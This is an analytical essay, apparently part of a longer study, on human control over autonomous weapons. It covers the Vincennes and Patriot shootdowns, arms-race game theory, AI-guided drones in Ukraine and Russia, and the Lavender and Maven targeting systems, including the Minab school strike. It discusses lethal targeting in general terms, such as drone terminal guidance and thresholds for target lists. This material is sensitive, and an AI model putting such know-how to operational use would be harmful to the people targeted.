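On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared tapes from the ship's computers, almost second by second, with what the crew remembered.

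According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily inside its air corridor, transmitting a civilian code, and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. The ship's crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

The misidentification began when an operator briefly picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set his equipment to interrogate the area around the airport, and it stayed on that area as the airliner flew away, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and a sailor put that label on the large display. When an officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody removed the label.

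Rogers had said he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held back because he had no electronic evidence that the aircraft was a fighter. In the half-minute before he decided, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. The air-warfare officer passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him. Rogers, who was following the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude, then turned the firing key.

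Most of the errors here were human. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of US Central Command, accepted a medical team's suggestion of "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit that expectation. Aegis worked as designed, and the investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. But the design made errors easier. Besides the missing altitude display, Bode and Watts point out that the system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who entered the old number would have read the Navy aircraft's altitude.

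The choice of mode explains little, since people identified the target, recommended the attack and launched the missiles. The one working Phalanx was in automatic mode, but under a "hold fire" order. The computer had the altitude right and a person had supplied the F-14 label, so the tapes support nearly the opposite of Singer's account, in which the crew was unwilling to challenge the computer.

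The inquiry may have been biased, since the US military was investigating itself and blamed Iran for much of what happened. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis, so a finding against the sailors may have suited them. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, who had endorsed the inquiry while chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. But the crew of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, supported the inquiry's central finding by also remembering the aircraft climbing, and their captain had judged it harmless.

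The shootdown is also a poor example of people being too slow. Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. That is far longer than a sea-skimming missile would have given him, but he spent most of that time on the gunboats and left the aircraft to subordinates he trusted. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

Rogers also had reason to fear waiting. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark*'s captain knew about the jet but did not fire, and the ship's Phalanx gun did not fire because the crew had left it on standby. Afterwards the United States gave its captains more latitude to shoot first. Some of the sailors might have lived if the Phalanx had been on automatic, and an assessment of automatic weapons should count such deaths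 as well as the people those weapons have killed by mistake.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. This time the machines did make mistakes.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, concluded that the criteria for that class were too broad. The Tornado's identification transponder had also probably failed. The battery lacked the codes for one of the two identification checks, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had incomplete information about what was in the air. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The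 board found that the crew had been trained to react fast and to trust the system, which encourages automation bias. It also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited.

The crew therefore had to decide whether to launch after the software made its mistake, but this did not prevent the launch. They had the authority to refuse, but almost no way to check the classification.

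On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The system's automatic mode seems to have been decisive. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without intending to fire, but in that mode the system launched as soon as they were ready. Scharre's account suggests that nobody decided to attack that particular target, and that the officer did not realise her order would cause a launch.

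The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Army had developed a largely automatic way of operating Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but was using it with so many friendly aircraft in the sky that even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training, and it did not find that they were incapable of exercising it.

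In these incidents, operators lacked information at least as often as they lacked time. Bode and Watts describe a similar lack of information in the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, which killed 298 people. The launcher was operating without the command vehicle and separate radar that normally accompany it, and its crew probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. A faster machine with the same poor information could have made the same mistake.

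### A standard that nobody announced

Bode, Watts and Hendrik Huelss argue that air defence has effects well beyond its own field. While diplomats debate how much human control a weapon should have, armed forces have been settling the question in practice.

Bode and Huelss define a norm as a shared understanding of what is appropriate, whether or not it is written down. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally or legally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works within an organisation. Suppose a navy finds automatic fire efficient and trains its crews to supervise it, and other navies buy the same equipment and copy the training. After some decades, officers regard a supervisor with a few seconds to intervene as an ordinary form of human control, and a practice adopted for efficiency comes to seem legitimate. They call this "silent norm-making", because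 no government ever has to defend the standard in public.

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least sixty states have used, and found that successive upgrades had tended to give machines more of the work. They argue that the operators' role is now both minimal and impossibly complex. Operators do little most of the time, then must understand within seconds what the machine is doing and whether it is wrong. Bode and Watts think control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's choices.

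Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told Parliament in 2014 that in British operations a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons. He said people also acquire nearly all the targets, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, and even there a human must authorise the release. For a gun in automatic mode, this authorisation can only mean that somebody has switched it on. The word "authorise" therefore covers two different levels of control, approving a single shot and approving whatever the gun may do for the rest of the watch.

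Astor also called Phalanx an exception, however, which suggests that the British government had not simply extended the practice to everything else. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, was similarly relaxed about Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. It thought both seemed to be under meaningful human control because they operate within tight limits, fire at munitions and allow a human override. Bode and Watts regard this view as complacent, but it could also be a sign that people who had thought hard about the matter saw a real difference between shooting at a rocket and shooting at a person.

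The argument has better evidence about what the systems can do than about how crews use them. Bode and Watts acknowledge that their catalogue relies on public material, including manufacturers' advertising, and that armed forces keep most of their rules of engagement secret. A system capable of automatic fire may therefore seldom be used that way. Their detailed cases are all failures, with no comparable sample of cases in which supervisors stopped a mistake. Bode and Watts do show that weak supervision has become common without much public argument. It would be better evidence that the standard has spread if a government cited Phalanx as a precedent to defend a weapon for attacking people.

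### How far the argument from speed reaches

The case for delegation is strongest when an object will arrive before anyone can assess it, waiting may be fatal, and the object's movement is enough to identify it. A missile crossing the sea at 850 metres per second, five metres above the waves, is one of the clearest examples. It has nobody on board, and no airliner flies like that. Hardly any change in the wider battle would make it wrong to shoot the missile down, so little is lost if an officer makes the moral judgement beforehand.

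The argument is weaker for aircraft, because they carry people and their movements are ambiguous. The Tornado was descending towards a Patriot battery because its base was nearby. A commander might still choose automatic fire against ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else, but the software has to tell the two apart reliably, which it did not do in 2003.

An attacker, like the commander with the parked truck, can usually take her time, and if she lets the target go, she normally loses an opportunity rather than her ship. A planned strike on a building can also wait. An officer has less time to strike a rocket launcher that fires on a town and drives off within minutes, and people may die if she delays. But minutes are enough for some human judgement, and software that finds the launcher sooner gives her longer to decide, unless her commander uses the time saved to demand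 more strikes.

A weapon bought for missile defence, the clearest case for automatic fire, can also be used against other targets. Phalanx and similar guns can fire at small boats, which usually have crews. The manufacturer of an upgraded Russian naval gun, the AK-630M-2, advertises it for use against "open enemy manpower and firing points on the shore". Automatic fire is justified against a missile approaching at 850 metres per second because people are too slow to respond, but that reasoning does not apply to soldiers on a beach.

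## Pressure from rivals and from jamming

A drone that hunts trucks usually doesn't need to be as fast as a gun that shoots down missiles, but the people who build and buy such drones have two other reasons for giving software more to do. They expect the enemy to do the same, and the enemy's jammers cut the link to the pilot. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law makes guidance modules for drones, gives the first reason in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). If Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, he says, "we've lost", and Ukrainians will have no chance to argue about ethics. This is Adams's premise that no state can risk holding back, applied to a country under invasion.

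### How fear can produce what nobody wants

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which one state arms to make itself safer, its neighbour feels less safe and arms too, and both end up with more weapons but no safer. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

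Autonomous weapons are hard to tell apart in this way. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes The Fourth Law's plan for sentry drones that would watch the sky over a trench and launch themselves at incoming drones. This use seems purely defensive, but Ukrainian firms design their modules to fit small strike drones, long-range drones and gun turrets alike. A rival who sees software picking out drones above a trench cannot rule out that someone has trained a copy to pick out trucks.

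Game theory shows how two governments might both automate even if neither wants to. Suppose each must choose between automation and restraint, which here means keeping people in charge of selecting targets. The numbers represent how much a state values each outcome.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Both automate | 1 | 2 |
| It automates alone | 5 | 3 |
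| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by automating whether or not its rival does. It gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival automates. Even if neither government is aggressive or foolish, both reason this way and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Rivals usually face each other for years, however, so each can punish the other. Suppose both promise to restrain until they catch the other cheating, and to automate for good after that. The discount factor, δ, is the value a state puts on a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. It is lower if a government is impatient, or if it fears that it may not exist by the next round. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats unseen for k rounds gets 5 in each of them and 1 in every round afterwards,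 which is worth (5 − 4δ^k)/(1 − δ). Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating if

δ^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

δ must be at least 0.5 if the rival sees the cheating after one round, and at least 0.84 if that takes four rounds. If a round is a year, a government that sees a one-in-five chance of being overthrown by an invader within the year has a δ of at most 0.8. It could keep a bargain if cheating would show within a year, but not if it would take four years to show.

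This is a serious problem for any limit on autonomy, because software is easy to hide. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a drone that attacks the target its pilot picked may have the same frame, camera and chip as one that picks its own, and a software update could turn one into the other after an inspection. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russian long-range weapons, notes that AI guidance is cheap, small and easy to move between platforms. According to CSIS, Ukrainian firms also encrypt their software so that Russians who capture a drone cannot copy it, and the same encryption would prevent an inspector from examining it. Unless negotiators can find a way around this, k is large, and a bargain can fail even if both sides would have kept it had they been able to see each other's compliance.

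The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts but are tempted to run after a passing hare. Here each state likes mutual restraint best, and automates only because it fears holding back alone. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and automation is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice once p exceeds two-thirds. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint may still automate if each puts the chance of the other's restraint at 60%, so they need reassurance more than threats.

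### Which game the states are playing

A government that was certain its rival would hold back would do the same in a stag hunt, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it would automate. In *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* (2026), the journalist Ramesh Jaura describes a "strategic trap" in which no major power wants to limit itself while it thinks its rivals will carry on. A government would say this in either game. A government in a prisoner's dilemma also has a reason to pretend that it is in a stag hunt, since it gains if the other side believes it and holds back.

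Governments' actions are better evidence. If a state automates when its rival has no such weapons and no plans for them, fear of the rival's automation is not the main reason. Internal planning papers, where historians can get them, would show whether officials worried about the enemy's autonomy or about their own shortage of pilots. Trials could measure how much a weapon gains by choosing its own targets rather than only following one a person has chosen. If the gain is small, a state has little temptation to automate alone, and the stag hunt is the better model. A government's willingness to let outsiders examine its software would also be informative, although a refusal might only mean that it fears copying.

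Ukraine's situation may not fit either game. CSIS reports that Ukrainian commanders want machines to replace soldiers at the front because Russia has far more people, and calls this "an existential necessity". Ukraine would still be short of soldiers if Russia gave up autonomy. A government that would rather see both sides automate than neither is not in a dilemma. The two countries are also already fighting, so most of what one gains the other loses, and they both prefer few of the same outcomes. The games fit armed rivals at peace better, because those rivals still share an interest in avoiding war.

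For now, letting machines choose targets looks more like a stag hunt than letting them steer does. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, judges that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable from a military point of view. One reason, given by an expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, is that an error by a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres on its own could endanger its own side or civilians. A commander gains little from being the only one with such a weapon. But better software would make automating alone more attractive, which could turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma even if no government changed its aims.

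### What happens when the link goes dead

Much of the fighting in Ukraine relies on FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that carry explosives and that pilots steer by live video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and a jammer drowns out both by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger installations that disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Even without jamming, the pilot can lose the video when the drone drops behind a hill or building just before it hits.

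Terminal guidance is software that flies this last stretch. With The Fourth Law's module, the pilot finds a vehicle on his screen and flips a switch, and a red square appears around it. One algorithm tracks the vehicle while another flies the drone. According to NPR, the onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, so the pilot can lock on from well outside the reach of a portable jammer. At 100 kilometres an hour, that distance takes 18 seconds. If the link is dead, the pilot cannot call off the attack during those seconds, even if a child walks up to the vehicle. An artillery crew likewise cannot recall a shell in the air. The pilot has delegated the flying, but he selected the target and judged that he should attack it.

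Software can also take over before the pilot has found a target. If jamming covers the whole area, or the area is too far away for a reliable link, the pilot can send the drone there to search on its own. He chooses the area and the kind of target, such as a truck, and the software selects the particular one. This is pre-authorisation, and it makes the drone an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense, unlike a drone with terminal guidance.

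A drone that waits for its pilot to choose a target already carries most of the technology it would need to find and attack one on its own. UNN's experts mention software that finds a target again after losing it, and if there are three similar trucks on the road, finding the same truck again comes close to choosing one. ZIR, another Ukrainian module that CSIS describes, already detects targets automatically from a kilometre away and can tell infantry, civilian cars, minivans and tanks apart. Its makers are working towards a drone that would search a zone without radio contact and attack what it finds there.

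### Hit rates and who reports them

The most widely repeated figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Bondar's interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but they use or sell the modules, and their agreement is no substitute for a trial. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2024 that an unnamed Ukrainian official expected AI to bring hit rates to around 80%. That forecast may have been accurate, or people may have kept repeating the same number.

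The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. The same official put the hit rate without AI at 30–50% for most units and as low as 10% for new pilots, while CSIS gives 30–50% for highly skilled operators. A skilled pilot who goes from 40% to 75% nearly doubles his hits, while a beginner might get several times as many. United24 Media, an outlet with links to the Ukrainian government, repeats a claim that AI makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective, in an article about Ukraine offering the technology to Britain. A hit means reaching the target or somewhere near it, so these rates do not measure whether the pilot or the software identified the target correctly.

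The economic case would still be persuasive even if the claims were somewhat inflated. The Fourth Law says its module costs about $50 to $100. Suppose a beginner flying $500 drones hits 15% of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. With a $100 module and a 75% hit rate, each hit costs $800. Even a skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time without the module spends $1,250 per hit. If the true hit rate with the module were only 50%, each hit would cost $1,200, saving the beginner about $2,100 but the skilled pilot only $50.

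Pilots disagree about how well AI targeting works. One told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance. Another, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles on rough ground. CSIS says a rival module can strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The pilots may have used different products, and a vehicle on a smooth road is much easier to follow than one on rough ground.

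Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military aimed to have AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. Azhnyuk says Ukraine will make over 7 million FPV drones in 2026, including those without guidance (Kakissis, 2026, *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*).

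### From following a target to choosing one

In March 2025 CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield and reported that people still made the decisions to attack. By mid-2026 those claims were harder to make, largely because of the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. An unnamed defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with "AI guidance and targeting" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That phrase could describe a drone that follows its pilot's choice of target or one that chooses its own.

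Informed people disagree about who chooses the Hornet's targets. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says that Ukraine can send hundreds towards a rough area over 100 miles away and have AI direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, in El HuffPost, reports a different account from Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment. He says that a person marks the target and the software only follows it, and that every system now in use keeps people significantly involved, especially in choosing targets. The same article mentions that the Hornet carries a Starlink terminal, which can lose its connection in a steep dive. So crews may choose the target when they have a connection and leave the choice to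 the software when they do not. Ukraine depends on Western support and so has reason to stress the human role, while a manufacturer has reason to advertise everything its product can do.

Some drones that people call autonomous do neither of these things. Rozouvan quotes a report by the Russian state news agency Tass in which a Russian security source said that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia simply follow pre-programmed routes. In that case a person has chosen the destination, perhaps days before the attack.

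The best-documented Russian case is a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* summarises the New York Times investigation, in which Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the debris concluded that operators had sent a small Molniya drone to a particular petrol station, where software chose what to hit, probably propane tanks. Reporters saw Nvidia minicomputers inside two unexploded drones from earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the device was its product. The evidence for what the software did comes mainly from Ukrainian specialists, who examined the code and images stored on an unencrypted module. Bondar said that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of such a Russian system killing civilians.

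The drones also had no antenna for remote control. According to the Polish paper, this alone would not prove much, because a drone on a pre-programmed route does not need one either. A rival who treated every missing antenna as proof of a broken promise would raise false alarms. Under the prisoner's dilemma bargain, where punishment is permanent, a single false alarm would end restraint on both sides.

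If the Ukrainian account is right, the Russian operators had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and left only the exact point of impact to the machine. The Insider's *В Украине впервые задокументировали гибель мирных жителей от российского дрона* adds that the drone failed to get round a building next to the station and exploded there. So the three people died at least as much because of where the operators sent the drone and how badly it flew as because of what its software had selected.

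Evidence about other Russian drones is thinner. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that both sides were in the early stages of testing automatic target selection in combat, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. In December the American analyst Rob Lee said that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and larger Geran drones against Kyiv, and planned to put AI into more of its long-range weapons in 2027. He added that automatic recognition still made a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). In Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, a Ukrainian air force colonel says that the jet-powered Geran-4 can recognise and follow targets, but that the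 extent of Russia's AI use is hard to assess. That admission is more credible because Ukrainian officials want more air defence and so have a motive to exaggerate the threat.

### Necessity, or many choices added together

The philosopher A. C. Grayling, writing in Prospect, states the case for necessity as a law that people will do whatever they can "if it brings advantage" to them. On this reading it hardly matters who governs, because any leader in a prisoner's dilemma will automate rather than risk losing to a rival who does. Jamming adds a physical constraint, since a remote pilot with no signal cannot steer, whatever his government thinks about human control. Maksym Savanevskyi, The Fourth Law's communications director, gave LB.ua an interview headlined *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("stopping development is already impossible", 2026).

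People who see machine authority as a political choice can argue that governments decide what counts as an "advantage" in Grayling's law, including how heavily to weigh dead civilians. Grayling himself ends by asking whether the world will simply let the process unfold. They can also point out that Savanevskyi's company sells the development he calls unstoppable. Azhnyuk contrasts machines that decide in microseconds with human control that takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days", but when his own team gave NPR a demonstration, a pilot picked the target on a screen and then let go of the stick. President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI may be making battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, and his remedy is political. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Рік до війни без людей?*, he concluded that Ukraine needs peace before then.

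Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy, by keeping the operator's link to the drone working. The pilot who found AI targeting unfinished expected more drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The American firm Shield AI first sent Ukraine reconnaissance drones that dealt with jamming by changing frequencies and using stronger links, and the Hornet has a satellite terminal. These methods have drawbacks. A cable limits range and can snag, and a satellite link depends on whoever owns the satellites. Armies choose among them by price, supply and the kind of target they want to hit.

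The case that terminal guidance is necessary is fairly strong. The technology is cheap and seems to work, and a country fighting for survival would give up a great deal by refusing it while gaining little for human judgement, because a person still selects the target. The case for letting software select targets is much weaker. A weapon can reach a fixed target using only coordinates, and a pilot can steer it to a moving target within reach of a cable or a working link. Jamming makes automatic selection necessary only against moving targets that no link can reach, and only if a commander insists on attacking them. Supply trucks far behind the Russian front are sometimes such targets. A government that is losing a war may feel that it has to attack them, but that pressure comes from what it stands to lose in the war rather than from jamming.

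Rivalry works through what governments want and what they believe about each other, so it isn't a technical necessity in Bimber's strict sense of determinism. A state in a prisoner's dilemma still gets 0 if it restrains itself alone, even if the payoffs have a political origin. Two states acting together have more options, because they can shorten the time that cheating stays hidden or give each other better reasons to expect restraint. Adams's premise rules out refusing together as well as alone, but Ukraine's position is evidence only about refusing alone.

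## Targeting software and the people who approve its output

When a drone searches a road and attacks a truck it selected, a machine has clearly taken over a decision. This is less clear with a decision-support system, because a person formally approves the targets. But if she approves nearly all of them within seconds, from a list she had no part in making, the software and the people who configured it have made most of the decision before she looks.

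### From raw data to an approved strike

Suppose an army wants to find the 30,000 members of an armed group in a city of a million adults. The software first takes in data such as phone records, locations, drone video and old intelligence files. Somebody has decided which sources to connect and how old an entry can be and still be used.

Engineers then give the software examples of known members of the group, and it scores other people by how closely their records resemble those members' records. If the examples include clerks who work for the group but never fight, the software will tend to give other clerks high scores.

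A commander also has to choose a threshold, the score above which a person goes on the list. The figures below are invented, but any program that makes errors involves this kind of trade-off.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members listed | 15,000 (50%) | 24,000 (80%) |
| Non-members listed | 1,940 (0.2%) | 19,400 (2%) |
| Total on the list | 16,940 | 43,400 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 11% | 45% |

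The loose threshold still keeps 98% of non-members off the list. But non-members outnumber members by about 32 to one, so nearly half the people on the list are non-members. By loosening the threshold, the commander adds about 26,000 people to the list without looking at any of them.

The software then ranks people. It might put the most senior first, or those whom aircraft can reach most easily, and the two orderings would produce rather different campaigns. It may also estimate how many civilians are near each person and remove any strike expected to exceed a limit on civilian deaths. By choosing a limit of two deaths or twenty, the commander makes most of the proportionality judgement for a whole class of people at once, even though the limit looks like a technical setting on a screen.

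An analyst then reviews each name, and an officer approves the strike. How many errors the analyst can catch depends on how much time she has and what other sources she can consult. If she sees only the records that the software used, she can notice a faulty inference but not a false record.

People make many judgements in this process, but nearly all are general and made in advance. The process resembles pre-authorisation, except that someone can still refuse a particular strike. The value of that power depends on how often they have the time and information to use it.

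### Lavender

The best-known case is an Israeli system called Lavender. Abraham (2024) investigated it for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call in *‘Lavender’*, which relied on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets. According to these sources, the system listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including low-ranking ones, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

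In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), the officers say the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require anyone to check thoroughly why the machine had picked a person, or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he would spend about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Abraham told Democracy Now! that a second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the army could strike when they were at home at night with their families. He also described the army's bombing policy as extremely permissive about civilian deaths.

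The army denied this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify each target.

Outside researchers also dispute part of this account. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say operators probably had more than a few seconds to decide. They cite a Washington Post investigation to argue that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. Their argument appears in a footnote and relies on one newspaper's reporting, so it hardly settles the matter against the testimony of six officers. Outsiders cannot check either version because the army has not released its logs.

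Both versions include a human decision, though they place it differently. Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, the length of the list did not force the army to review names that quickly. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could spend an hour on each of 37,000 names and finish in about 46 days. An army may not have a hundred analysts to spare, or may not want to wait 46 days, but those are decisions about staff and tempo.

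### Maven in the war against Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes its successor as an overlay that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on troops, then turns an observed threat into options for striking it. The software company Palantir builds the current version, the Maven Smart System. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that twenty people in an American army corps using the system could match a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

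The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, proposed hundreds of targets during planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and that it also assessed the results of strikes. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* gives a figure of more than 1,000 options on the first day. Neither figure shows how many of the targets the United States hit came from the software rather than from planners' existing files.

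American officials stress that people made the decisions. A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", and NDTV adds that humans still fired the weapons. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, so no single commander could have considered each strike with any care. Individual officers may have had longer than 86 seconds per target, because many work at once and planners can prepare targets weeks ahead.

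Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with success. An officer reviewing the 700th target can ask whether it is the right building, but she is in no position to ask whether the campaign needs another target, even though the answer affects how much military advantage the strike offers.

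Supporters of targeting software often expect it to spare civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and found that such harm increased when the military introduced it. The timing alone cannot show that the software caused the increase, since an air force that strikes more often will usually kill more civilians with or without it.

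### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian city of Minab. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon opened an inquiry. In July, *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (Mabourakh, 2026) accused the Trump administration of withholding the results. The findings below come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, most of them anonymously, and from news outlets that relayed its report in September.

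The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by about 2017, and brightly painted buildings and a football field a year later. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note went into a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list it as a military facility.

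Several later decisions made it less likely that anyone would catch the error. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, nobody from those teams reviewed the site. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes. Officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

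These accounts support the claim that reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but not that AI chose the school, since people had made the wrong database entry years earlier. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The same kind of error can happen without AI. According to the US government, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

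Maven may have given staff false assurance. Staff who think a program has checked a list probably won't check it themselves, though they might if they knew nobody had. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine old intelligence for signs that a target is no longer valid. One person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found anomalies. So software might well have prevented the deaths in Minab if anyone had asked for that function earlier.

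### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Minab is a single case, so it cannot show how often people accept bad advice from a machine. Psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure this tendency, called automation bias, directly.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, after answering, they received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether the suggestion was right.

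Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after advice. That figure includes good corrections as well as bad ones, and rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so it is not a rate of automation bias. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Participants also followed a fully trained human analyst more often than a fully trained algorithm, which suggests that some of what people call automation bias is ordinary deference to an adviser who sounds competent.

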